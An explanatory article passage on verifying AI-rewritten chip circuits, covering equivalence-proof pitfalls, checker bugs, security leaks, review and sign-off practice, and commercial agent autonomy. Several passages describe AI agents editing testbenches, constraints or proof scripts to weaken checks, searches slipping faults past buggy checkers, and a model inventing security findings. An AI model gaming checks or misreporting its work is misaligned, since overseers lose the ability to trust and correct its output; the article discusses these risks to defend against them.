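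Current systems are probably better than the record suggests, because it includes results from older models. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025. More capable agents also fail for different reasons. *TicTacBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can make circuits meet their timing targets, found that weaker agents often failed to make good use of the timing reports. For agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, between 71% and 82% of the failures came from poor choices about the design itself. Current models could still have trouble with a large accelerator, since the four tested in *AIChipBench* succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts.

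Where a project relied on tests alone, some of its gains may come from errors that nobody found. Hsin and colleagues accepted any circuit that passed its testbench. Cuyckens and colleagues used formal checks for most of their designs, but they tested the microscaling MAC on 100,000 random blocks of numbers per format and allowed errors of up to 0.1%. That tolerance is far larger than the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the optimizer could have saved area by computing less precisely. The tests would also have a 37% chance of missing a fault that affected one block in 100,000. If each MAC in a chip processed one block per cycle at the first TPU's clock speed, that fault would occur about 7,000 times a second in each one.

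## Errors that an equivalence proof does not catch

A complete equivalence proof rules out the rare faults that random tests miss, but it applies only to the comparison that the engineers set up. The reference design may be wrong, or the comparison may leave something out. The proof also doesn't check properties that aren't part of the chip's function, such as how fast it can run.

### Bugs in the reference design

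A rewrite that is equivalent to a faulty circuit has the same fault. If Intel had run an equivalence check in 1994 between the Pentium's original divider and a new version, the new version would have passed only if it returned the same wrong quotients. A version with the missing table entries filled in would have failed, and the tool would have reported a division that the original got wrong. Engineers should therefore find out which circuit is right before rejecting a rewrite. An automated search that discards every failing candidate would also discard this evidence of a fault in the original.

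Even designs that many people have tested contain bugs. *SymbFuzz* (2025) describes a tool that tests processors with automatically chosen inputs. On four well-known open designs, the tool found every bug that earlier tools of this kind had found and 14 new ones, including a security vulnerability in OpenTitan, an open design for security chips.

To find such bugs, engineers need to compare the reference with something else, such as a C model that another person wrote from the specification. They can also write properties, which are rules the circuit must always obey. For example, a divider's remainder must be smaller than the divisor unless the divisor is zero.

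Language models can write properties too. In *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write about 18 properties per task for a floating-point unit and a processor. The proof tool could read 86% of the properties for the floating-point unit and 91% of those for the processor. Of the readable ones, about 8% and 11% were never triggered, because the situation they describe never came up in any proof or simulation. Such a property passes without checking anything, as a rule about division by zero does if nothing ever divides by zero.

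When a property fails, the mistake may be in the circuit, the specification or the property, so Tan and colleagues have a model examine the counterexample and decide which to correct. Specifications are often the problem. On five difficult tasks, ten circuits written from the same description behaved in four to nine different ways. Adding the properties to the description as explicit requirements reduced the number of different behaviors to between one and three.

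*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them like code, including with random inputs.

### Mistakes in setting up the proof

Constraints tell the proof tool which inputs to consider. Each of these three looks reasonable for a circuit that adds up products:

```verilog
assume (in_valid == 1);          // a new product arrives on every tick
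assume (!(in_valid && clear));   // "clear" never comes with a product
assume (clear == first_tick);    // each sum starts with a "clear"
```

On the first tick, the third line requires "clear" to be on and the first line requires a product to arrive, but the second line forbids both at once. No input sequence meets all three constraints, so any statement about "all allowed inputs" is true. Engineers call such a proof vacuous, and the tool would accept a rewrite that always outputs zero.

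A vacuous proof looks like any other success, though it may finish suspiciously fast. Engineers can detect it by asking the tool for an input sequence that meets all the constraints. They can also put a deliberate error into the rewrite and confirm that the check fails. Similar filters exist for AI-written properties. In *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification*, Liu, Lu and colleagues describe LASSO, which uses nine theorems to discard properties that are trivially true.

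A constraint can also be too strong without contradicting the others. If the engineers keep only the second line, many inputs remain, so the proof isn't vacuous. But a rewrite that mishandles a "clear" signal arriving together with a product would still pass, because the constraint excludes that combination. To catch such errors, engineers can turn each constraint into a property of the logic that feeds the circuit. They can then try to prove that this logic never sends the forbidden combination, or at least have the simulator report an error whenever it does.

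Black boxes are another common source of mistakes. To make a proof easier, engineers can mark a block as a black box, which tells the tool to ignore its contents. The tool gives the block's outputs the same arbitrary values in both designs and checks that the two copies receive the same inputs. This is safe only if the two copies do the same thing. If an AI agent had reduced the MAC's product to 15 bits inside a black-boxed multiplier, the proof would still pass because the tool ignores the multiplier's contents. A script can confirm that the code inside each pair of black boxes is identical, and any pair that differs needs its own proof.

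Outputs can also drop out of the comparison. Tools usually pair outputs by name, so if an agent renames `overflow` to `ovf`, both may go unmatched. If the tool only prints a warning and compares the rest, the rewrite would pass even if `ovf` were stuck at 0. A safer script lists every output of the reference and fails if any is missing from the comparison.

An equivalence proof can also miss errors that involve unknown values. In Verilog, dividing by zero gives an unknown result, so a checker may accept any value from the rewrite then. But the manufactured reference returns a definite value, perhaps all ones, and existing software may rely on it. A rewrite that returns a different value could pass the check and still break that software. Engineers can look for this problem by comparing the rewrite with the reference's netlist as well as its RTL, or by proving that the reference never produces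 an unknown output for allowed inputs.

### Bugs in the tools

Synthesis tools and equivalence checkers are large programs with bugs of their own. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools* (Herklotz and Wickerson, 2020) presents Verismith, a program that generates random Verilog, runs it through a synthesis tool for FPGAs (reconfigurable chips), and checks whether the netlist still matches the code. In 18,000 hours of computing on five tools, Verismith found 11 bugs that the researchers reported. Seven produced wrong circuits, three were crashes, and one was in a simulator. Verismith found no bugs in Quartus Prime, one of the commercial tools.

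One of the wrong circuits came from an error in a single constant. The code compared a two-bit input with −1, written as the negative of a one-bit 1. The tool, Vivado, should have widened the 1 to 01 and negated it to get 11. Instead, it widened the 1 to 11, which it negated to get 01. The finished circuit therefore responded to an input of 01 instead of 11.

Researchers have continued to find bugs in synthesis tools. In *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues add or remove logic in parts of a circuit that don't affect its outputs, then check whether the synthesized versions still behave the same. They reported 15 bugs in five months, and developers confirmed nine of them as new. *Bottom-Up Generation of Verilog Designs for Testing EDA Tools* (2025) describes a generator that engineers have used to test Jasper, a commercial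 verification platform. The paper reports that earlier generators used fewer than 40% of Verilog's grammar rules, so they had little chance of finding bugs in how tools handle the rest.

These studies mostly tested FPGA tools, which differ from the synthesis tools for accelerators such as the TPU. The strongest evidence about the checkers themselves comes from *Who checks the checkers?*, in which Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial tools. These tools compare a circuit with a model in C++ or SystemC, a C++ library for describing hardware. One vendor had advertised "100% confidence" in the result.

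The program Equifuzz writes a small random calculation without inputs, such as 1 + 1, and runs it to find the answer. It then has the checker try to prove that the calculation is equivalent to a circuit that always outputs that answer. If the checker reports a counterexample instead, the counterexample shows the value the checker computed for the calculation, say 5. The researchers then have the checker try to prove that the calculation equals 5. If that proof succeeds, the checker has accepted two different designs as equivalent.

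Researchers found 16 bugs in equivalence checkers. In nine of them, the tool wrongly reported equivalence, and vendors had confirmed seven of these nine by the time of publication. In one example, the code stored −1 with two binary digits after the point and then converted it to an 8-bit whole number. The correct result is 255, but the checker accepted 252 because it copied the lowest eight bits without first removing the fraction. Every bug required a combination of at least two language features. The vendors' tests typically cover features one at a time, which may explain why they missed these bugs.

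Donaldson, who helped develop Equifuzz, reports that the vendors have since confirmed and fixed the bugs. He says he isn't fully convinced that bugs in such tools are very dangerous in practice. His doubt is reasonable because a checker bug lets an error into a chip only if the design has a mistake exactly where the checker is wrong, and because random test programs combine features in ways that engineers rarely do.

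An automated search is more likely than an engineer to produce a faulty design that the checker wrongly accepts, because it can submit far more candidates. If a checker wrongly accepted one in 100,000 faulty candidates, an engineer who made ten mistakes would almost certainly have all of them caught. A search that submitted 10,000 faulty candidates would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one through. Pardalos and colleagues add that an attacker could exploit a checker bug to get malicious code through verification.

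#### A second tool

One remedy is to repeat the proof with another tool, but the tools have to be independent. Herklotz and Wickerson used Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, to translate circuits for their equivalence checks. When they tested Yosys itself, a mistake in how it read Verilog could therefore affect both sides of the comparison and go unnoticed. They suggest comparing the Yosys netlist with one from a different synthesis tool, or simulating both the Verilog code and the netlist.

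Zhu and colleagues list several checkers that a team could combine, including the open-source tools ABC and EQY and commercial products from Synopsys and Cadence. EQY is built on Yosys, so a team that already uses Yosys for synthesis would gain more from one of the commercial products.

#### Proofs that another program can check

The other remedy is a written proof that a separate program can check, like the proofs SAT solvers produce. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains that in LRAT, a common format for SAT proofs, each step lists the earlier steps it depends on, so the checking program doesn't have to search for them.

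A public competition, the Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC), has required such certificates for proofs about circuits with registers. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, by Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, reports that checking the certificates added little work and that the winner outperformed the best earlier tools that didn't produce them. The 2025 rules kept the requirement for the track on bit-level circuits.

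Developers of equivalence checkers have been slower to adopt certificates. When Seufert and Scholl published a checker that produces them in 2026, they knew of no other dedicated equivalence checker that did. They explain that ABC's sequential checker simplifies the problem by moving registers and rewriting logic, the same kinds of changes it is supposed to verify. A certificate would have to cover every one of these simplifications.

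A valid certificate can also prove something about the wrong circuit. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) describes this problem in AMulet2, the algebraic tool for verifying multipliers. When AMulet2 replaces a multiplier's final adder with a simpler one, it produces one certificate for the replacement and another for the algebra. Separate programs can check both certificates, but neither check confirms that the formulas came from the right circuit file. If AMulet2 compared the wrong pair of circuits, the multiplier could be wrong even though both certificates were valid.

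Kaufmann and Saccomani solve this by having Lean, the proof language, read the circuit file itself. Lean works out the formula for each gate and compares it with the certificate. It also checks that the SAT proof is about the adder replacement that the algebra relies on. The result is a single theorem that the circuit in the file multiplies correctly. They did this for 192 different 64-bit multipliers, and Lean checked each theorem in under seven minutes.

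The proof requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its small proof-checking kernel, because the final calculation is too large for the kernel alone. It also requires trusting the translation from Verilog, which the theorem doesn't cover because the file describes the circuit as AND gates and inverters.

### Properties outside the function

An equivalence proof treats a circuit as logic that always settles before the next clock tick. Real gates take time to switch and draw current, and factory workers have to be able to test them. The table shows how a rewrite can cause problems even when it computes the right function.

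| Property | What can go wrong | Which check covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A signal arrives after the clock tick | Static timing analysis, which adds up the delays along each path |
| Peak power | Many gates switch at once and the supply voltage dips | Power analysis with realistic workloads |
| Clock crossings | A register reads a signal while it is changing | Clock-domain-crossing analysis, which looks for unsafe connections |
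| Reset | The rewrite needs a longer reset than the chip provides | Simulation of the real start-up sequence |
| Testability | A manufacturing defect doesn't affect any output that the factory can observe | Test-pattern generation, which reports the share of possible defects it can detect |

At the first TPU's clock speed of 700 MHz, a signal has about 1.43 nanoseconds to pass from one register to the next. If a smaller circuit needs 1.5 nanoseconds, the next register may store the wrong value, even though the logic is correct. Teams check timing repeatedly after synthesis and physical design, so they usually catch this before manufacture. Peak power is harder to check because it depends on what the chip is doing. For example, clock gating can reduce average power but make thousands of MACs start on the same tick, which suddenly increases the demand for current.

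Clock crossings are especially easy for an optimizer to damage. Many chips have parts that run on separate clocks, and a counter's value may have to pass from one part to another. When a binary counter goes from 3 to 4, it changes from 011 to 100. All three bits change, but not at the same moment, so the receiving side could read any number from 0 to 7. Engineers avoid this with a Gray code, in which only one bit changes at a time. The code for 3 is 010 and the code for 4 is 110, so the receiver reads either 3 or 4.

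The circuit converts the count to Gray code before the crossing and back to binary afterward. Logically, the two conversions cancel out, so an AI agent could remove both to save area. An equivalence check that assumes every bit arrives cleanly would accept the change. The chip would then fail only occasionally, perhaps depending on its temperature, and the failure would be very hard to reproduce.

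An equivalence proof can miss a reset error if it assumes a longer reset than the chip provides. For example, a rewrite that passes the reset signal through two extra registers may need reset to stay on for at least three clock cycles. A proof that assumes ten cycles of reset would pass, but a chip that provides only one could start in the wrong state.

For factory tests, engineers connect the chip's registers into chains so that a testing machine can load values into them and read the results. Clock gating can stop part of a chain unless a test signal keeps the clock running. Engineers often turn this signal off in an equivalence check because they are comparing normal operation, so the proof doesn't show whether a rewrite has disconnected the signal.

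Language models can help repair some of these problems. Zheng and colleagues describe a system called ViTAD that analyzes late signals and unsafe clock crossings before asking a model for a repair. With GPT-4o, it fixed 71% of the faults that researchers had inserted, compared with 54% without the analysis. Any repair changes the circuit, so the design team has to run the equivalence check again.

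### Leaks and other security flaws

Two circuits can compute the same results but leak different amounts of information about the data inside them. A gate uses more energy when its output changes, so someone who measures a chip's power consumption many times may be able to work out a secret key. Designers of encryption circuits can prevent this by masking, which splits each secret bit into two random-looking shares. To hide a bit *a*, the circuit picks a random bit *a*₁ and stores it together with *a*₀ = *a* XOR *a*₁, so that neither share alone reveals anything about *a*.

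The circuit then has to calculate without ever bringing the shares together. To compute *a* AND *b*, it needs, among other terms, *a*₀ AND *b*₁ and *a*₁ AND *b*₁, where *b*₁ is one of the shares of *b*. A careful design mixes a fresh random bit into the first term before adding the second. But an optimizer could notice that

(*a*₀ AND *b*₁) XOR (*a*₁ AND *b*₁) = (*a*₀ XOR *a*₁) AND *b*₁

The right side uses one fewer AND gate. It also computes *a*₀ XOR *a*₁, which is the secret *a*, so one wire in the circuit now carries the unprotected bit. The outputs are the same for every input, so an equivalence checker would accept the rewrite.

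Timing can leak secrets too. A circuit that checks a 16-byte password might compare all the bytes before it answers. A rewrite that stops at the first wrong byte would save power, but an attacker could measure how long each answer takes and guess one byte at a time. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2^128. An equivalence check that only requires the same answers in the same order would accept this rewrite, though one that compares outputs on every clock cycle would reject it.

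This matters less for a plain multiplier than for the parts of a chip that encrypt memory or check software at start-up. Those parts are still attractive to optimize because the savings can be large, as they were for the AES circuit in the clock-gating study. Engineers can't tell from lower average power whether the remaining power depends more or less on the key. They can test this by simulating power with a fixed secret and with random secrets and looking for a statistical difference. A simpler precaution is to exclude protected circuits from automated rewriting and set the synthesis tool not to restructure them.

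AI-written RTL can also have ordinary security flaws, such as a missing permission check, a debug port left open, or a register that still holds a key that should have been erased. An equivalence proof offers some protection if the reference design is secure. For example, removing a permission check changes the function for some input, and the proof will fail if it covers that input. A new AI-written design has no trusted reference, so it doesn't get this protection.

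The security studies in the survey by Zheng and colleagues mostly measure whether language models can find or repair flaws, not how often they introduce them. MARVEL reported 51 findings on a chip design based on OpenTitan. Nineteen were real vulnerabilities, 14 were warnings, and the model made up the other 18. In another study, GPT-4 found at least one working repair for each of 15 security bugs, but only 3,862 of its 7,500 attempts succeeded. FLAG, a tool that looks for suspicious lines of code, found the right line in 51 of 201 cases. Most of these results come from older models, and newer models are probably better. Even so, a language model's review should supplement a human security review, not replace it.

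### Modes that the proof excluded

A block can pass every check on its own and still fail when software uses it in a way the proof did not cover. Suppose an accelerator's multiplier supports 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but the team expects to use only the 8-bit mode. An engineer limits the equivalence check to that mode, and an AI agent finds a smaller circuit that passes. Later, a new neural network needs more precision, and the compiler team turns on the 16-bit mode, which is still in the chip's manual. The multiplier can then give wrong results, because the new circuit was proved equivalent only in 8-bit mode.

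The network might give slightly worse answers, or one layer might produce strange values, so programmers would probably look first for a mistake in the model or the compiler. The same could happen with the 23-bit accumulator if new software used a weight of −128.

Before manufacture, engineers can look for such conflicts by running real software on a model of the whole chip and checking for violations of the proof's constraints. Ordinary simulation is too slow for much of this. One second of operation at 700 MHz takes 700 million clock cycles. A simulator that runs 1,000 cycles a second would need about eight days. An emulator, which uses special hardware, might run a million cycles a second and finish in about 12 minutes. Zheng and colleagues describe emulators and FPGA prototypes as a way to run large workloads that are impractical in software simulation.

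But this covers only programs that exist before the chip is made. Accelerators stay in use for years, and their software keeps changing. The compiler can reject programs that use a forbidden mode, as it could with the accumulator's forbidden weights. In principle, engineers could also prove that the software always obeys the constraints, but such proofs have taken a lot of work. Donaldson notes that seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, needed about 165,000 lines of proof. He expects AI to reduce that work considerably, and his new project, Keystone, is meant to produce verified software for running language models.

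The chip itself can also detect forbidden inputs. For the accumulator, a small circuit could set an error flag whenever a weight of −128 arrives. In a grid like the first TPU's, where weights enter from the top, one circuit per column would be enough.

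## Human review and the decision to manufacture

After the simulations and proofs are run, engineers decide whether a rewrite goes into the chip. They mainly review the assumptions those checks depend on, for example by asking whether a constraint is true and who will notice if it stops being true. At sign-off, a smaller group decides whether the whole design is ready to manufacture.

### Reviewing one rewrite

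TPU designers validated AlphaEvolve's rewrite, but Google hasn't described how. The 23-bit accumulator shows what such a review could involve. The reviewer starts with the difference between the old and new code:

```diff
- reg signed [23:0] total;
+ reg signed [22:0] total;

- assign result = total;
+ assign result = {total[22], total};
```

The last line copies the sign bit so that the output still has 24 bits. The reviewer also checks which other files the agent changed. Optimizing this circuit does not require changes to the testbench, the constraints or the script that runs the proof, so any such edit needs its own justification.

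Next, the reviewer asks why the rewrite works. A good answer here is that the largest total, 256 × 128 × 127 = 4,161,536, fits in a signed 23-bit number, which can hold up to 4,194,303. This is more useful than "the proof passed", even if that is true, because the calculation shows the reviewer that the rewrite depends on a constraint on the weights. It uses 127, although a signed 8-bit number can have a magnitude of 128.

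The circuit's designers can't confirm that constraint themselves. Someone on the compiler team has to confirm that the compiler never produces a weight of −128, and agree to tell the hardware team before that changes. The designer of the control logic has to confirm that every sum starts from zero and has at most 256 products. *Teaching Agentic AI to Think Like an Engineer* (Andersen, 2025), an article for the chip-design software company Synopsys, recommends reviewing changes to constraints and exemptions from verification like code, with a short note on the reasons.

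The reviewer also looks for checks that didn't finish or that someone waived. A waiver is a recorded decision to accept a warning or skip a check. OpenTitan's *Ibex Processor Core Checklist*, which covers a processor core in an open-source chip project, contains several waivers. In one, the team had no way to check clock crossings in the core alone, so it left that check to the sign-off of the whole chip. This is reasonable if someone does the check later, so the waiver should name who will do it.

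Finally, the team reruns its whole-chip tests with the new circuit in place and with monitors that report any violation of the constraints. The record of the review could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Exact versions of the reference, the rewrite and the proof script |
| Reason | The largest total is 4,161,536, which fits in 23 bits |
| Constraints | No weight is −128 (confirmed by the compiler lead); sums start from zero and have at most 256 products (confirmed by the control-logic designer) |
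| Proof | Complete; compares all 24 output bits |
| Waived or inconclusive checks | None |
| Whole-chip tests | All passed, with no constraint violations |
| Approval | Names of the block's designer and a verification engineer, with the date |

The record is most useful later. For example, an engineer who wants to add a 512-product mode two years on can learn from it that the accumulator is too narrow.

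### Sign-off for the whole chip

AnySilicon's *The Ultimate Signoff (TapeOut) Checklist* defines sign-off as the formal approval process that confirms a design is ready for manufacture. Companies rarely publish their own checklists, but OpenTitan does. Open Se Cura's *Signoff Checklist* is an older copy, which the project applies to each block of the chip. Its final stages include these requirements:

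| Area | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Code | An independent designer has reviewed the RTL, and a committee has approved every remaining waiver for suspicious code |
| Deleted registers | Reviewers have approved the list "one last time" |
| Simulation | The nightly tests have all passed for at least a week, with 100% code and functional coverage |
| Proofs | The tools have proved every property, with none undetermined |
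| Software | Engineers have reviewed software-visible changes and known bugs that they won't fix |
| Open bugs | None |

The item on deleted registers is useful for reviewing AI rewrites. A deleted register may have been redundant, but its deletion may also be a sign that someone disconnected the logic that used it.

The layout has its own checks. Design rule checks confirm that the factory can print the shapes, and other tools check timing and power. The service company Tessolve includes the history of constraints and late changes in the records that go with a finished design.

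According to OpenTitan, the engineer responsible for a block proposes moving it to the next stage in a separate change request, so that other reviewers can challenge the move. A technical committee handles the final sign-off. The project then freezes the block and records the exact version of the code. If someone later finds a bug, the block returns to development until the team has fixed the bug and signed off the block again.

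Under rules like these, a block changed by even a good optimization has to qualify again for its design and verification stages. OpenTitan's production chip included changes to reduce area. At one milestone, OpenTitan reported that all blocks had reached at least the "feature complete" design stage, but that blocks without major changes since the previous tapeout had reached later stages of both design and verification.

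The week of passing tests creates a similar problem for an automated search. If the search finds a slightly smaller circuit every night and the team adopts each one, no version is ever tested for a full week. The team therefore needs a cutoff date for optimizations some time before the RTL freeze. OpenAI's major changes to Jalapeño continued up to the day of the freeze, so any long test runs on the final code would have had to come afterward.

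### The rising cost of a late change

Before the freeze, a team that finds an error edits the code and repeats the checks. After layout, the same correction requires an engineering change order, which modifies a design whose gates and wires are already in place. Semiconductor Engineering reports that on advanced processes these orders often take many passes through physical design and a lot of manual work, at the point when the chip should be going to the factory. After tapeout, fixing an error usually requires a respin, which means manufacturing a revised version of the chip.

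The cost of an error affects whether a rewrite is worth adopting. Suppose a company plans to spend $2 billion manufacturing an accelerator, and a rewrite makes the chip 0.25% smaller, saving about $5 million. If an error in the rewrite would cost $500 million in new masks and lost time, the rewrite is worth adopting only if the chance of an error is below 1%.

In the earlier example of a search filtered only by simulation, about 1.2% of the surviving circuits were wrong. At that rate, the expected loss is $6 million, which is more than the saving. If a proof and a review reduce the chance of an error to one in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $50,000. However, if a correct rewrite arrives after layout, repeating the physical design and its checks might cost more than the rewrite saves.

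### Reviewing every rewrite or a sample

A team that adopts hundreds of rewrites may want to review only some of them. A random sample works well for estimating how often rewrites are faulty, but it can easily miss a particular error. If a team adopts 100 rewrites, two of which are faulty, and reviews 20 at random, the chance that it reviews neither faulty one is (80 × 79)/(100 × 99), or about 64%.

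It makes more sense to divide the rewrites by risk. Andersen suggests defining which decisions an AI agent can make by itself, which need a review and which always belong to people. For accelerator circuits, the rules could be:

- **Automatic approval:** the tool has a complete proof that the outputs match on every cycle, the proof has no constraints, and the change affects no clock crossing, reset or protected circuit. Engineers still review a random sample to see whether the rules work.
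- **Review by an engineer:** the rewrite depends on a constraint, changes when results arrive, or adds or removes registers.
- **Decision by named people:** the proof is inconclusive, someone wants a waiver, or the RTL freeze has passed.

Many of the rewrites that save only a few gates would need no individual review under these rules. The 23-bit accumulator change would need one, even though it is only two lines long.

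### A correct circuit that nobody understands

A proof can cover every input without telling an engineer why a circuit works. Programmers know a similar situation from tricks like this one, in which `b` is a number from 0 to 255:

```c
r = (b * 0x0202020202ULL & 0x010884422010ULL) % 1023;
```

The result is `b` with its eight bits reversed. Anyone can confirm this by trying all 256 values, but few people could work out from the code why it works. The multiplication makes five shifted copies of `b`, the mask keeps one copy of each bit, and the remainder moves each bit to its new place, because 2^10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1023. A chip designer would never use this code, since reversing bits in hardware only requires crossing wires, but an AI search could produce arithmetic circuits that are just as hard to read.

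A circuit whose registers hold unfamiliar combinations of bits is safe to manufacture if the proof and its assumptions are sound, but it can be hard to debug afterward. When a chip misbehaves in the laboratory, engineers read out its registers and compare the values with what they expect. They can recognize a partial sum in an ordinary accumulator, but in this kind of circuit they may not be able to tell a correct value from a wrong one. A proof of the RTL doesn't help if the cause is a manufacturing defect or a signal that arrives too late.

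Late corrections are also harder when nobody understands the circuit. An engineer who does understand it can often fix it by changing a few gates, or sometimes only the upper layers of wiring. Otherwise, the team may have to go back to the reference design or run the search again, and either could change much more of the layout.

The team can reduce these difficulties by keeping the material from the proof. The reference design shows what the outputs should be on each cycle, and engineers can use the proof's invariants to translate the rewrite's register values into the reference's. For a carry-save accumulator, for instance, the invariant is that the two registers add up to the ordinary total, so a debugging script could add them and display the result.

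Andersen argues that people won't trust an agent that can't explain itself, however fast it is. But a language model can write a convincing explanation for a faulty circuit, just as an engineer can. A team should therefore require the proof in every case and use the explanation to find hidden assumptions. Whether it should also reject a proved circuit that nobody can explain depends on how much the circuit saves. A saving of a few percent may justify some difficult debugging in a multiplier with thousands of copies, but probably not in a control circuit that appears once.

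### Keeping the proposing agent away from the checks

To keep an agent from weakening the checks on its work, a team can accept only circuit files from it and run the checks on a clean copy of everything else. Ding and colleagues took the same precaution with AI-written invariants. People other than the agent's operators should own the checking scripts, and any change to those scripts should be reviewed separately.

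This conflicts with how some vendors describe greater autonomy. In Synopsys' *How AI is Supercharging Chip Design Workflows*, agents at level 4 of a five-level scale can adjust steps, settings "and even input files to improve results". That permission is useful during a search, when an agent may need to try different synthesis settings, but it would be dangerous in the final equivalence check.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main vendors of chip-design software, have adopted Nvidia's OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can do. A sandbox like this can keep an agent away from the proof scripts, but only if the customer configures it to.

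Cadence has its agents collect specifications, diagrams and existing design data into what it calls a Mental Model, which they treat as the ground truth. If the Mental Model contains a misreading of the specification, the same error could end up in both a new circuit and its tests, so the tests might not catch it. An engineer should therefore review the Mental Model itself.

### What commercial agents may do alone

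Agents from the three vendors became much more independent during 2026. In February, Siemens (2026) announced a set of agents for its Questa One verification software and described a role for engineers in each agent's work. In May, Cadence's *The Rise of the Autonomous Engineer* (2026) introduced what the company calls full, or level 5, autonomy for its ChipStack agent. In July, Synopsys (2026) announced a "fully autonomous" verification agent.

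| Agent | What it can do alone | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Verification planning, Siemens | Draft the plan from the specification | Engineers approve each step |
| Code and clock-crossing checks, Siemens | Set up and run the analysis | Designers review the results and choose fixes or waivers |
| ChipStack, Cadence | Write RTL and tests, run simulations and proofs, correct bugs in the RTL | Engineers decide critical design questions and give the final sign-off |
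| Verification agent, Synopsys | Plan tests, run them, improve coverage and find the causes of failures | The announcement describes no approval step |

Synopsys describes checkpoints for engineers in an earlier, level 4 workflow, and Andersen advises keeping human review wherever mistakes are costly, so the missing approval step doesn't mean that Synopsys wants people out of the process. Customers were still evaluating the new agent in July.

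Cadence's arrangement depends on which questions count as critical. Fixing an RTL bug can involve deciding what the circuit should do, such as whether "clear" or a new product takes priority when both arrive together. If the agent treats this as a routine repair, an engineer may never see the choice. A customer could avoid this by requiring approval for every change to the circuit's function and letting the agent make changes that a tool has proved equivalent.

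Siemens' agents can suggest waivers as well as fixes. A waiver is the quicker way to remove a warning, so an engineer with hundreds of warnings may be tempted to accept the suggested waivers in bulk. OpenTitan makes this harder by requiring a committee to approve the waiver file.

Siemens also has an agent that can work without supervision. Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) gives an example in which an engineer asks it to characterize a library of standard cells, which means measuring each cell's delay and power under different conditions. The engineer adds "I am going to bed" and tells the agent to resolve any problems on its own. The agent doesn't edit the circuit, and Siemens' conventional simulation tools check its work at every step. But later timing checks rely on these measurements, so a wrong delay for one common cell could affect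 thousands of paths. It would be sensible for an engineer to compare the new library with the previous one before the team uses it.

Vendors claim large speedups. Cadence says ChipStack can cut a five-week verification cycle to less than a day, and Synopsys says its agent produces verified RTL up to 50 times faster. In *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, Burke (2026) notes that the Synopsys figure still lacks audited baselines and that hardware engineers treat autonomy levels as marketing until someone proves them. Other reported gains are smaller. Burke reports that a Synopsys workflow AMD is evaluating has cut debugging time by 25–40% in early results. In GamesBeat's *Cadence unleashes ChipStack AI Super Agent for chip design*, an engineering director at the chipmaker Altera credits ChipStack with cutting verification effort about tenfold in some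 areas, with an engineer involved throughout.

### Hundreds of agents for each engineer

OpenAI's hardware team already works with far more agents than people. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes Richard Ho, the team's leader, as saying that its engineers set "hundreds of them" to work overnight on verification, timing and area. Other AI systems read the logs, look for the causes of failures, and adjust parameters and tool flows. Ho said this is much less straightforward than writing software, where an agent can write code, compile it and run a test.

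A person has to decide which of the agents' overnight changes to keep. If 200 agents each propose a 50-line change, a careful reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need 25 hours to read all 10,000 lines. If automatic checks reject 90% of the changes, the remaining 1,000 lines would take two and a half hours, which is possible but still a large part of the day. Agents that write better code would increase the reviewer's work, because more of their changes would pass the checks.

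Hardware teams have little spare time to review AI-written circuits. In the 2026 industry survey, Verification Academy found that verification takes up roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. Verification Academy also lists trust, explainability, integration and data quality among the main barriers to using AI in verification. These findings do not show how many errors teams miss when they review AI-written circuits.

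More direct evidence comes from a 2006 study of about 2,500 software code reviews at Cisco, published by SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. SmartBear recommended reading no more than 400 lines at a time and no faster than about 500 lines an hour, because reviewers who went faster found fewer defects. The reviewers could ask questions of the colleagues who had written the code.

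A 2023 Stanford experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues bears more directly on over-reliance. Some participants solved security-related programming tasks with an AI assistant, and others worked without one. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less tended to write code with fewer vulnerabilities. The assistant was much weaker than current models, which make fewer simple mistakes. But better models could make reviewers less attentive, since it is hard to stay alert for an error that appears once in a thousand changes.

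A hardware team can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by occasionally adding a known fault to the changes awaiting review, much as mutation testing measures a testbench. If reviewers approve a rewrite with a missing constraint, the team knows that it is giving them too many changes or too little information. Someone must keep a list of the added faults and confirm that none remains in the design. The team can also limit the number of changes it accepts each day and let the agents spend the rest of their time on proofs.

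### AI rewriters under safety standards

Data-center accelerators don't normally have to meet safety standards for cars or aircraft, though an accelerator in a driver-assistance system may have to. These standards already include rules for tools that might make mistakes, so they are a useful guide for other chips too.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has developers ask two questions about each software tool. Could a malfunction introduce an error into a safety-related design or fail to detect one? If so, how likely is the rest of the process to prevent or catch it? The answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

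| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | High confidence of catching it | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Yes | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At the other levels, developers have to justify their trust in the tool, for example by testing it or evaluating how its maker developed it.

An AI rewriter can introduce errors. If engineers used its circuits without a reliable check, it would probably be at TCL3 and difficult to qualify. A language model can give a different answer each time, and its maker may replace it within months, so tests on one version are weak evidence about the next. But if a complete equivalence check follows every rewrite, developers can argue for high confidence that they will catch its errors, which puts the rewriter at TCL1. The argument fails for errors that the equivalence check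 doesn't cover, such as a damaged clock crossing, unless other checks do.

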